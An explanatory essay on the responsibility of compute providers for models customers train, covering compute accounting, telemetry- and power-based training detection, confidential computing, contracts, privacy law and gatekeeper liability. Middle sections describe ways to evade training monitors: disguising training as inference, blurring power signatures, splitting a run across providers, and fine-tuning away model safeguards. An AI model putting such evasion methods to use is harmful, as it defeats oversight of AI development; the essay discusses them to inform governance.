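# Responsibility of compute providers for AI models that customers train on their infrastructure

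## Who supplies the computing power for AI models, and what could they be responsible for?

A compute provider is an organisation that lets others use its AI chips for payment, under a partnership or as a grant. Many AI developers rent a data centre full of these chips because building one costs so much up front. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, own very little of the hardware they use. They rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others, according to estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

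Some models that customers train on rented or donated chips cause harm or violate the law. For example, a customer might train on copyrighted books without permission, or remove the safeguards from an existing model and publish the result. The customer is the obvious party to pursue, but may be anonymous, bankrupt or out of reach abroad. The provider usually has an address and assets, and it supplied something the customer needed. Whether that makes the provider responsible for the outcome depends on what it supplied, to whom, and what "responsible" means.

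### From data and chips to a released model

Current AI models consist mostly of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run or modify the model. During training, software repeatedly feeds examples through the model, measures the errors and adjusts the weights slightly. Specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), do the arithmetic.

Developers start by collecting and cleaning data. In pre-training, they use this data to produce a general "base model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Some developers use their own chips, and others go to a compute provider. Developers then refine the base model for particular uses, combine it with other software (such as a chat interface or a filter for harmful requests) and release it.

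Training from scratch means going through all of this. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, which needs far less computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model. Running a finished model, called inference, uses its weights to produce answers without changing them.

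The gap between the first two is enormous. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model, and a rough estimate takes one multiplication:

training compute ≈ number of chips × rated operations per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Nvidia's H100 chip, which analysts commonly use as a yardstick, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, eight H100s perform about 3 × 10²⁰ operations in a day, and 100,000 of them perform about 3 × 10²⁶ in 90 days, roughly a million times as many. When a customer fine-tunes someone else's model on eight chips, nearly all of the resulting model's abilities come from an earlier training run, probably at another provider.

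Inference uses little computing power per answer but runs continuously. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to inference and half to research and training, and that in 2024 most of the computing power for research and training went to experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. So even where one provider serves one developer, it can be hard to say which chips were used to make which model.

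Compute providers stand between the firms that make the chips and the developers that use them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard description of this position. Typically the provider sells infrastructure as a service (IaaS), renting out raw computing power, storage and networking on which the customer runs its own software. The customer logs in remotely, uploads its data and code (or the weights of a model it wants to fine-tune), runs the job and downloads the new weights.

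After that, the provider's connection to the model depends on how the developer releases it. A developer that keeps the weights private and sells access needs chips running constantly to produce answers. Those chips often come from the same provider, which can still switch them off. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and run on whatever hardware they like, so the provider can't withdraw the model by closing the developer's account. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that developers cannot revise their design and training choices once the weights are public, and that copies are hard to trace as they spread.

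### The main kinds of provider

The large cloud providers, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google, together took 67 per cent of what businesses worldwide spent on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. That figure covers all kinds of cloud computing, including web hosting. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. They don't rent out all of it. Google, for example, divides its chips between its own AI laboratory, other internal uses and cloud customers, according to Epoch AI.

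Specialist GPU clouds, or "neoclouds", mainly rent out AI chips. CoreWeave is the largest, and Channel Dive, a trade publication, names Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda as rising competitors. Much smaller firms sell to almost anyone. Massed Compute's *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand* advertises hourly GPU rental with no contract, a one-hour minimum and set-up in about 90 seconds.

At the other extreme, a provider builds a cluster for one customer. Amazon's Project Rainier, which spans several US data centres, has nearly half a million of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips. Amazon says it provides more than five times the computing power Anthropic used to train its earlier models. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it was using over a million Trainium2 chips in all to train and run its Claude models, and committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS technology over ten years. Amazon, which had already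 invested $8 billion in Anthropic, invested another $5 billion the same day. According to Amazon, the two companies' engineers talk almost daily about matters ranging from low-level optimisation to the design of future chips. It would be odd to treat this relationship like a one-hour rental, though both are sales of compute.

Finally, some providers charge little or nothing. Companies and public bodies give researchers free or below-cost compute, called research credits, usually after an application and with conditions. Governments also run supercomputers that scientists can apply to use. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a taxonomy of collective ways to run AI, cites the American and European programmes as proof that large-scale public provision is "no longer hypothetical".

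It is not always obvious which firm is the provider. *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026) describes a deal in which the investors Macquarie and GIC fund and own the buildings while Anthropic pays rent. Large cloud companies rent some of their chips from other firms. SpaceX, which trains its own models, also rents out capacity to two competitors, Anthropic and Google. Heim and colleagues treat the legal entity that owns and operates the data centre as the provider. They include firms that use all their chips themselves, so that no firm can avoid a rule by calling its use "internal". For deciding who should answer for a customer, the more useful test is who lets the customer use the chips. Under that test, a landlord who supplies only floor space, power and cooling would not be a provider, although a regulator might still want to talk to the landlord.

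### Four meanings of "responsible"

People who say that a compute provider should be responsible may have quite different things in mind.

Responsibility may mean that the provider should pay damages for a wrong the customer committed, which lawyers call secondary liability. The person wronged has to sue and prove whatever link between provider and customer the law requires.

People who call for compute providers to be responsible may also mean that a provider should owe a regulator a duty of its own, such as checking who its customers are. A provider that skips the checks can then be fined even if every customer turns out to be harmless. Heim and colleagues compare this with the duties of airlines, which must verify passengers' identities, keep records and in some cases refuse boarding, and with banks' duties against money laundering. Compute providers already have some such duties, for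 example under data-protection law and laws on child sexual abuse material.

A third meaning of responsibility is contractual. CoreWeave publishes a "shared responsibility model" under which clients are solely responsible for the software and data they bring, while CoreWeave looks after the buildings, power, network and chips. This settles responsibility between CoreWeave and its client, but it does not bind a regulator, or an author whose books ended up in the client's training data and who never signed the contract.

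A provider may also deserve moral blame for helping a customer it had good reason to distrust, even if no law forbade the sale. Conversely, a legislature may give providers a duty because they are well placed to carry it out, without assuming that they have done anything wrong. Much of Heim and colleagues' argument is of this kind, although they argue for "legal obligations and ethical responsibilities" together.

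A rule can impose one of these without the others, as a recent change in US policy shows. In May 2026, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) described Chinese companies' rentals of advanced American chips in other countries as "perfectly legal", although members of Congress were already attacking them as a hole in the export controls. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department announced a rule to close it by requiring licences for advanced AI chips sent to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. The rule takes effect after 90 days, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). It changes the suppliers' duty to a regulator, although the rentals are the same kind of transaction as before. A licensing requirement like this one does not give injured people a claim for damages or settle whether the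 earlier rentals were wrong. It may also conflict with contracts, because Tan found that many Chinese customers had reserved capacity for five to seven years.

Four existing bodies of law offer possible models for compute:

- Contributory copyright liability makes a supplier liable for a customer's infringement, but in US law since March 2026 only if the supplier induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to it.
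- Safe harbours for online intermediaries shield services such as web hosts from liability for what their users do, often on condition that they act once they learn of it.
- Arms-brokering law regulates those who arrange or facilitate weapons transfers between other parties, even if they never hold the weapons.
- Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, long familiar in banking, require a business to verify who its customers are, assess the risk, keep records and report suspicious activity.

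Copyright liability and the safe harbours are mainly about who pays damages. Brokering law and KYC rules create duties to the state.

### Four example cases

A rule can seem sensible for one provider and absurd for another, so it helps to test each rule on specific cases.

An unknown customer could rent eight chips for a day from a small GPU cloud, fine-tune an open-weight model until its safeguards are gone, and publish the harmful version. The job would cost between $526 and $678 at the mid-October 2026 prices in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), which range from $2.74 per chip-hour in actual transactions to $3.53 in advertisements. The provider would earn very little and have hardly any contact with the customer. Proposals for know-your-customer (KYC) checks on training are usually aimed at a different kind of customer, which *Beyond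 Training* (2026), a study of how to govern models in use, describes as large, identifiable and running a long job.

In the second case, a leading AI company trains its models on a cluster that its partner built for it, as in Project Rainier. The partner knows which company is using the chips and that they are for training frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. It may also own shares in the company or sell the finished product. Amazon, for example, sells access to Claude through its cloud service, where Anthropic says more than 100,000 customers use it. If the company infringed copyright in training, or the model later injures someone, the partner would struggle to argue that it had no connection to the company.

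In **Case 3, the third-country rental**, a company from a country under an arms embargo rents chips in a third country. Tan's examples are Chinese, and the United States has long had an arms embargo on China. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used around 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia, and Tencent struck a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000. The chips stay in the third country, and only data crosses the border. INF Tech's reported purposes were financial and scientific, so the case also has to cover a customer whose work appears civilian but might have military uses later.

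**Case 4: the university grant.** A university team applies for and receives free computing time, either on a public supercomputer or through a company's research credits. It trains a model and publishes the weights, and someone unconnected with the university then adapts the model to do harm. The provider made no money from the team, but it chose the project from among the applicants, perhaps because the team promised to publish.

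## What can a compute provider see, and what can it stop?

Courts and regulators usually ask what a supplier knew and what it could have done about it. The answers differ widely between the four cases. A university team has to describe its project to get free computing time, and Amazon's engineers talk to Anthropic's almost daily. A small GPU cloud that rents eight chips to a stranger for a day has only a payment, a few account details and some readings from its own hardware.

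### What ordinary business reveals

Heim and colleagues went through the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six commercial ones. They sorted the information into five groups:

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
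| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Readings from the whole cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably by running more slowly |
| Readings from each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably by running more slowly |
| The job itself | Code, training data, training settings | No, by design | No need |

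Billing records are the most dependable information a provider has, because a customer can't run a job on chips it hasn't rented. Identity checks are less dependable. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, lists ways around them, including stolen credentials, shell companies and access bought from someone who has already passed.

Most of the evidence that a customer was doing something wrong would be in the bottom row. A folder of pirated books appears on a bill only as a quantity of stored data. Removing a model's safeguards can take the same chips for the same time as teaching it medical vocabulary. The provider meters traffic leaving its network, so it may notice a large download, but it can't tell from the size whether the file holds model weights or something else.

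Providers are physically able to look at customers' data and models, because chips calculate on unencrypted numbers. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, point out that on an ordinary rental anyone with enough control over the host machine can read the customer's data and weights. That includes whoever runs the hypervisor, the software that divides a machine among customers. Providers promise not to look, and the large ones offer systems that keep their own staff out. They know little about what customers run partly because they sell privacy, and customers with valuable secrets would probably go elsewhere without it.

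### How much training could the chips have done?

Billing records alone put a ceiling on the size of the model a customer could have trained. Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate "compute accounting". In its simplest form it applies the formula for training compute to the chips and hours on the customer's bill. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for the 16-bit numbers that developers commonly use in training. If a job achieves 40 per cent of that speed (its utilisation), one chip running for 90 days performs:

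9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations

Reaching 10²⁵ operations in that time therefore takes about 3,250 chips, and reaching 10²⁶ takes about 32,500. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 per chip-hour, renting the chips would cost about $19 million for the smaller run and $192 million for the larger one, so a provider would notice either customer.

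A real training run gives a rough check on the method. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's use of 16,384 H100s for 54 days to train Llama 3 405B. The formula gives 3.0 × 10²⁵ operations for those figures, while Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵. Some shortfall is expected, because Meta's paper describes the 54 days as a snapshot of a longer run.

The estimate depends heavily on the chip speed and utilisation assumed. Nvidia also advertises nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for the H100, but that figure assumes half the numbers are zeros the chip can skip, which developers rarely arrange in training. Training with 8-bit numbers can double the speed, and a provider may not know which format the customer used. Heim and colleagues say that 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take around 60,000 H100s at 34 per cent utilisation. With Nvidia's 16-bit rating and the same utilisation,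 the formula gives about 38,200. Such an estimate can show that a customer is near a threshold, but it can't settle a dispute about which side the customer is on.

This precision doesn't matter for the unknown customer in Case 1. Eight H100s running for one day perform about 1/37,000 of 10²⁵ operations, and thousands of harmless jobs are the same size. In Case 3, INF Tech used 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Nvidia rates these at more than twice the speed of the H100, so together they could pass 10²⁵ operations in about eight weeks. The provider would know that INF Tech had the capacity to train a very large model, but not whether it did.

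A customer can also spread a training run over several providers, moving the partly trained model from one to the next. If it rents 32,500 H100s for nine days from each of ten providers in turn, the run totals 10²⁶ operations, but each provider sees only 10²⁵. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend watching the rate of use as well as the total, because few customers need that many chips at once.

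### Telling training from other work

A customer could use the same 3,250 chips to train one large model, train fifty small ones or answer users' questions. Researchers have tried to distinguish these uses with measurements that contain no code or data.

A compute provider can tell training from inference because training involves extra work. When a model answers a question, data passes through it in one direction, which is called the forward pass. Training also works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then updates the weights. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, looked for traces of this extra work in nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They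 recorded 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip and trained a classifier to separate training from other work such as inference, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It missed about 1 per cent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the other work.

Rahman and Tajdari then tried to evade their own classifier over five rounds, using 20 families of disguise for training. One disguise mixed short bursts of training into long stretches of inference. Several worked well until the researchers retrained the classifier on examples of them. The hardest to detect were designed by an evader who knew exactly how the classifier worked. The classifier caught between 43 and 87 per cent of these when it had not been trained on the particular disguise. It caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training spread over several chips, because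 the traffic between the chips provided more evidence.

All of this assumes that the readings are genuine. A provider is better placed than an outside inspector to verify this because it controls the machine. But many clouds give the customer's virtual machine control of the whole chip, so the software that reports the readings runs on the customer's side. These providers would need a separate channel to the hardware.

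Network traffic is another clue, at least for large jobs, because chips training the same model keep exchanging results. Jiang and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud built a tool for a provider that knew only which machines each customer had rented. It groups the chips that send each other data, then merges groups that occupy the same set of machines. From one minute of traffic records, it identified 19 separate training jobs on 2,880 chips, and the customers confirmed the result. The team wanted to find network faults and already knew that the cluster was running training jobs, so the test is weak evidence of how often the tool would mistake other work for training. The tool would also miss the customer in Case 1, because eight chips usually sit inside one machine and their traffic never reaches the network switches.

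Power meters work independently of the customer's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. The most successful, a light form of fine-tuning hidden among inference, escaped detection fairly often until they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power when the weights update. The experiment covered only one chip, and other models may behave differently.

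Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a single power meter for a whole data centre would be enough to detect AI training. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Their method tracks this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. An operator can blur the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each cycle, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87 per cent of runs that used the most effective version of this disguise. In small-scale tests, the disguised runs also needed 93 to 267 per cent more computation to get the same result. However, the power data was simulated, and any other job with a similar rhythm would set off the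 alarm.

Both power studies are designed for an inspector who distrusts the data centre's operator. Such an inspection would be useful in Case 2, where the provider is the developer's business partner and may not want to report the developer. For an ordinary provider watching its customers, error rates matter more. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rate, 10,000 non-training jobs would produce about 300 false alarms. Heim and colleagues worried that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each alarm could lead to a report to a regulator.

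A more basic difficulty is that many customers openly rent the chips for training. With a perfect detector, the small GPU cloud would learn that its one-day customer was fine-tuning a model, which is legal and common. Detecting training is most useful where training is restricted or where a customer has said that it isn't training. Even then, detection may become less effective over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their designs converge, and that developers can increasingly improve a model's results by using more computing power on inference instead.

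### What encryption hides

AWS, Microsoft and Google all offer encryption for stored data, and AWS and Microsoft let customers keep the keys to themselves, according to Lu. A provider without the keys can't read the stored files, but the data still has to be decrypted for the chip to work on it. Confidential computing is meant to protect the data at that stage. The processor encrypts the memory of the customer's virtual machine with keys the host never has, and data is also encrypted on its way to the AI chip. Before sending anything, the customer can check a signed report from the hardware, called an attestation, to confirm what is running.

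Until recently, customers could not easily hide large training jobs from their compute provider. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that Nvidia's H100 left both the chip's main memory and the direct links between chips unencrypted. The Blackwell generation encrypts both. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, a company that sells this kind of protection, measured the slowdown on a machine with eight Blackwell chips. Inference slowed by 1 to 3 per cent when they had configured the software well, and training by 10 to 13 per cent. Customers can therefore now hide their work from the provider with a modest slowdown, and most who do so will have ordinary commercial reasons. The tests measured speed and assumed the protection was secure. Gu, Valdez and colleagues studied the H100 version in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) and found it hard to inspect because Nvidia keeps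 so much of the design secret.

Confidential mode switches off the detailed profiling tools that engineers use to see what a chip is doing. The provider can still see who is paying, how many chips they have and for how long. Asad and Grunseid also found that confidential mode left energy use unaffected, so power meters may still be able to recognise training, though this would need to be tested. The provider can also stop a job it can't read. As Gu and colleagues explain, the protection covers secrecy and tampering but not availability, so whoever controls the host can cut off the service at any time.

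Heim and colleagues suggest that customers might eventually also use the same technology to prove a particular fact about a job, such as the type of training data, without revealing anything else. In 2024 this use still needed development work.

### What the contracts allow

A provider's practical power over a customer comes largely from its terms of service. Lu compared the 2025 terms of the three largest cloud providers. AWS forbids customers to use its services for illegal or fraudulent activity, to violate other people's rights, or to encourage violence, terrorism or "other serious harm". Google also prohibits illegal activity and violations of others' legal rights, as well as viruses and any "invasive" purpose. Microsoft also bans some malicious uses.

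Rules like these would cover a customer whose training infringes copyright, because infringement violates someone's rights. They are less clear about Case 1. Removing a model's safeguards is not itself illegal in most places, and whether it encourages serious harm depends on what the model can do and who gets hold of it.

But the terms also limit providers' access to customer data. AWS reserves the right to investigate suspected violations, but promises not to access or use customer content without consent unless the law requires it. Microsoft denies its staff access by default and says that it gives governments data only in response to a valid legal demand. Google's terms are looser and allow it to process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services. None of the three says that it will actively monitor customers' content for law enforcement, and Lu found no public sign that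 the leading providers examine the details of the models customers train. A provider that may investigate but may not read the customer's files can only check logs, ask the customer questions and look at public information.

Specialist GPU clouds divide responsibility in a similar way. CoreWeave's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes clients responsible even for the operating systems and firewall settings on their virtual servers, and does not specify what CoreWeave may do about a client that misuses those servers. Contracts for large dedicated clusters are mostly confidential. They may give the provider more rights to inspect, but a customer that has promised to spend over $100 billion could probably refuse to grant them.

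### Two customers that lost their service

Cloud companies have cut off well-known customers. The following two cases show how a provider learns enough to act, though neither was about training a model.

AWS hosted Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. Three days after a crowd stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, AWS told Parler that it would suspend the account. AWS wrote that it had reported 98 posts to Parler over several weeks that clearly encouraged violence, and that Parler had no effective way of dealing with such posts. The posts were public, so AWS didn't have to look inside Parler's servers to find them. Parler sued, arguing that the contract gave it 30 days to fix the problem. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore the service, noting that Parler had not denied breaking the terms and that the contract allowed an immediate suspension.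 About a month later, Parler was back online with another host.

The second customer was Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported that the unit was keeping a vast collection of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. In May, Microsoft had said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. It opened a new review after the report, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, said it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. According to Smith, the reviewers used Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails, and never looked at the customer's content. He said they found support for parts of the story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands.

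Microsoft already had many of these records but learned what to look for from journalists with inside sources. In both cases the warning came from outside the hardware. Someone who fine-tunes a model in private leaves no public posts and is unlikely to attract an investigative reporter, so the first outward sign may be the published model.

### When stopping comes too late

A provider can refuse a customer, limit the number of chips the customer can use, pause a job or close the account. Heim and colleagues rate action against a whole account as highly feasible, and providers do it regularly. When Heim and colleagues wrote, providers could not block one model and leave the rest of the account alone, because that would have required inspecting the customer's code or data.

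These powers last only as long as the customer needs the provider's machines. Model weights are files, and the customer can copy them quickly. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in about two minutes. Training software also saves the weights at intervals, so a customer whose job the provider interrupts may already have a usable model. *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 had apparently moved its recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, weeks before Microsoft acted. In Case 1, the customer could leave the same evening. In Case 4, the provider chose a project whose whole purpose was to publish the weights.

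In Case 2, the provider retains more control as long as the developer keeps its weights private. But if Amazon cut off Anthropic, Anthropic could move some of the work to the other companies it rents from. Amazon would also lose one of its largest customers and damage its own investment, so it could hardly act on suspicion alone.

### The privacy objection

If providers see too little to act in time, the government could order them to look more closely. Lu argues that such an order might well be unconstitutional in the United States, depending on what the provider had to look at.

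The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't restrict a company that examines customers' files for its own reasons, but courts treat the company as an agent of the government if it searches mainly to help the authorities. The closest precedents concern images of child sexual abuse. Courts accepted that Facebook, Google and Microsoft had searched for these images for their own reasons, even though a statute obliges them to report what they find. Lu doubts that a cloud provider could make the same claim about inspecting training data. The leading providers don't appear to inspect it now and advertise that they can't, so if they started, a court would probably conclude that they did so because the government told them to.

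The customer must also have had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu thinks encryption helps create one, much as a lock does for a briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that it doesn't, because encrypting a message is like writing it in a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has never protected. The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on this, but its more recent decisions tend to support Lu's view, since they give the contents of mobile phones and their location records more protection than comparisons with physical objects would suggest.

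Usage records get much less protection. Under the US third-party doctrine, people generally can't claim privacy in information they voluntarily give to a business, such as the phone numbers they dial. Lu expects courts to treat customers' names, payments and chip-hours the same way.

Providers could also object under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts allow the government to require disclosure of plain, uncontroversial facts, so a duty to report that a customer used 32,500 chips for 90 days would probably survive. A duty to report whether a model could help malicious hackers is harder to defend because it requires a judgement, often about a model the provider can't see. Lu thinks an order to build a way into the provider's own encryption would be the most vulnerable to this challenge. Some scholars reply that encryption code is not speech because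 it only performs a function. The courts could have settled this in 2016, when the FBI demanded that Apple write software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone by other means.

These limits apply to the US government, not to governments elsewhere or to providers that choose to change their terms and inspect jobs. Nor do they rule out all monitoring. Lu proposes that lawmakers ask only for objective usage figures and transaction records, and restrict which companies have to supply them. Privacy-preserving technology could also help. For instance, firmware on the chip might report how much computing a customer used and where, without exposing the data. Lu accepts the drawback that the easiest figures to collect are not the best indicators of how dangerous a model is.

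The boundary between usage figures and content is also less clear than this proposal requires. A classifier infers what a customer is doing from power readings, which can reveal more than that. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier experiments that used side channels to recover a network's design, its weights and even users' text. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that pointing a heat sensor at a house was a search. The ruling relied on the special status of the home, so it wouldn't carry over directly to a data centre, but a regulator that required fast power meters could expect customers to cite it. Limiting how often the meters take readings would help. Kimpson and colleagues need only two readings a second to recognise a large training run, whereas Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million.

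## When does it make sense to hold a supplier responsible for what a customer does?

Most suppliers aren't held responsible for what their customers do. A shop that sells a kitchen knife is not liable for a stabbing, and an electricity company is not liable for fraud committed on the computers it powers. But Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, mention some exceptions: bars that serve drunk customers who then drive, landlords who take too few precautions against crime, and people who let criminals sell counterfeits on their premises.

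The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, tried to work out when such exceptions make sense. A gatekeeper is a third party that can prevent a wrong by withholding a service the wrongdoer needs. An accountant, for example, can refuse to approve a fraudulent company's books. Gatekeeper liability penalises those who provide the service anyway. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied Kraakman's four conditions for such liability to the internet:

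- The misconduct is serious, and workable penalties on the wrongdoer can't deter it.
- Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever other suppliers are available.
- Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent third parties, which turn out to matter a great deal for compute.

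### Can penalties on the customer do the job?

Suppose a customer would gain $50,000 from a wrongful training run, and the authorities catch one such customer in a hundred. The fine would have to exceed $5 million to make the run unprofitable on average, and a customer with $20,000 in the bank could not pay it. Huang explains in a University of Chicago dissertation that this is why governments involve gatekeepers, meaning businesses that already deal with the wrongdoer. Prisons and investigators are expensive, while a gatekeeper may notice the problem earlier and more cheaply.

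The unknown customer in Case 1, who rents eight chips for a day to strip a model of its safeguards, fits this description. The leading AI company in Case 2 doesn't, because authors whose books it copied know whom to sue and it can probably pay. Direct penalties would fail in Case 2 only if the harm were large enough to bankrupt the company, and then its compute provider might not be able to pay either.

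A lawsuit against a developer can also fail for lack of proof. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, and that responsibility is spread across developers, application builders, deployers and users. Adding the compute provider as a defendant wouldn't help much, because the injured person would still have to show what caused the harm, and the provider knows less about the model than the developer does.

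### Would providers act anyway?

A small GPU cloud earns a few hundred dollars from the customer in Case 1, and any harm falls on strangers, so the cloud has little reason to pay someone to investigate. Well-known companies also have reputations to protect, as Microsoft did when newspapers reported on Unit 8200. But a provider's reputation is at risk only if the public can connect the provider to the harm, and nobody may ever learn which cloud an anonymous customer used.

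Heim and colleagues warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" when a provider is also the developer's business partner, because both companies profit from rapid progress. They suggest more outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and rules to keep the two companies sufficiently independent. Auditors have faced a similar conflict of interest. After the energy company Enron collapsed, the legal scholar John Coffee argued that auditors' close relationships with their clients let them monitor those clients but also gave them a reason to keep quiet.

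### Can a refused customer go elsewhere?

If one GPU cloud turns away the customer in Case 1, another will rent them eight chips the same day. The customer could also buy a few chips outright if the model is small enough. A customer that needs 32,500 chips for 90 days has far fewer options, because five companies own most of the world's AI computing power. But the biggest developers may stop needing a provider for some of their work. Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in investing in their own computing power, and that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's AI chips in 2026.

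Customers may also be able to train models without a single large cluster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites start-ups that trained models with up to 10 billion weights on chips spread across continents, though it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with frontier training. It also describes an argument by a writer named Mueller that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. That seems right for small models, but for the largest ones it depends on how quickly distributed training methods improve.

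Lichtman and Posner, who wanted to hold internet service providers partly liable for viruses their subscribers spread, faced a similar objection. If 199 countries regulated their providers well and one didn't, criminals everywhere could route their attacks through that one. They replied that domestic providers could still block viruses arriving from abroad, and that a group of large countries could refuse internet traffic from countries with lax rules. The first reply doesn't work for compute, because an American provider can do nothing about a model that someone trained abroad and posted online. The second works better, since countries that control the supply of advanced chips can attach conditions to their sale.

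### What would detection cost?

Kraakman distinguished three roles a gatekeeper might play. In Zittrain's summary, bouncers turn away people who fail a simple test, chaperones monitor and influence clients over a long relationship, and whistleblowers alert the authorities.

A small GPU cloud could check a customer's identity and compare the name with a list, but it would be poorly placed to supervise the customer's work. A $200 review would use up about a third of the price of the Case 1 job, and the reviewer still couldn't see the code. Amazon's engineers already work closely enough with Anthropic's to supervise at little extra cost. A committee that reads applications for free computing time could also supervise. Heim and colleagues would limit the duties to providers and customers involved in very large jobs, costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Checks would be a tiny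 part of the bill for those jobs, but they wouldn't cover the customer in Case 1.

No case meets all four conditions comfortably. Case 1 meets the first two and largely fails the others. Case 2 is nearly the reverse, because the provider could watch the developer closely but the law can usually reach the developer without the provider's help. The foreign company in Case 3 is probably the best fit, if the rule covers enough countries. The company is hard to punish from abroad, the provider profits from the rental, and a cluster of 2,300 advanced chips is easy to notice. In Case 4, a stranger misuses the university's model after its release, so the provider could have prevented the harm only by refusing a legitimate project.

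### The argument for liability

Lichtman and Posner start with a case where supplier liability is unnecessary. A shop employs a van driver who is easy to identify and rich enough to pay for any accident. It doesn't matter much which of them the law holds liable, because they can agree in their contract who takes which precautions and bears which risks. Amazon and Anthropic could do the same, so making Amazon liable might mainly lead them to add a clause in which Anthropic promises to cover Amazon's losses.

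The arrangement fails when the driver has no money or can't be identified, or when the parties can't bargain. Lichtman and Posner then consider two reasons for making the supplier pay. One is control, meaning the supplier is in a good position to detect or deter the wrong. Legislators don't need to know which precautions work best, because a supplier that has to pay for harm will have its own experts work that out.

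The other is what economists call the activity level. Even a supplier that can't prevent the harm may do less of a harmful activity if it has to pay for the damage. If one in every 10,000 one-day rentals led to $1 million of damage, each rental would cause $100 of damage on average. A liable provider would add about $100 to the price, and some customers would decide their jobs weren't worth the higher price. Lichtman and Posner doubt that this alone justifies liability, because the higher price also drives away customers whose work benefits other people.

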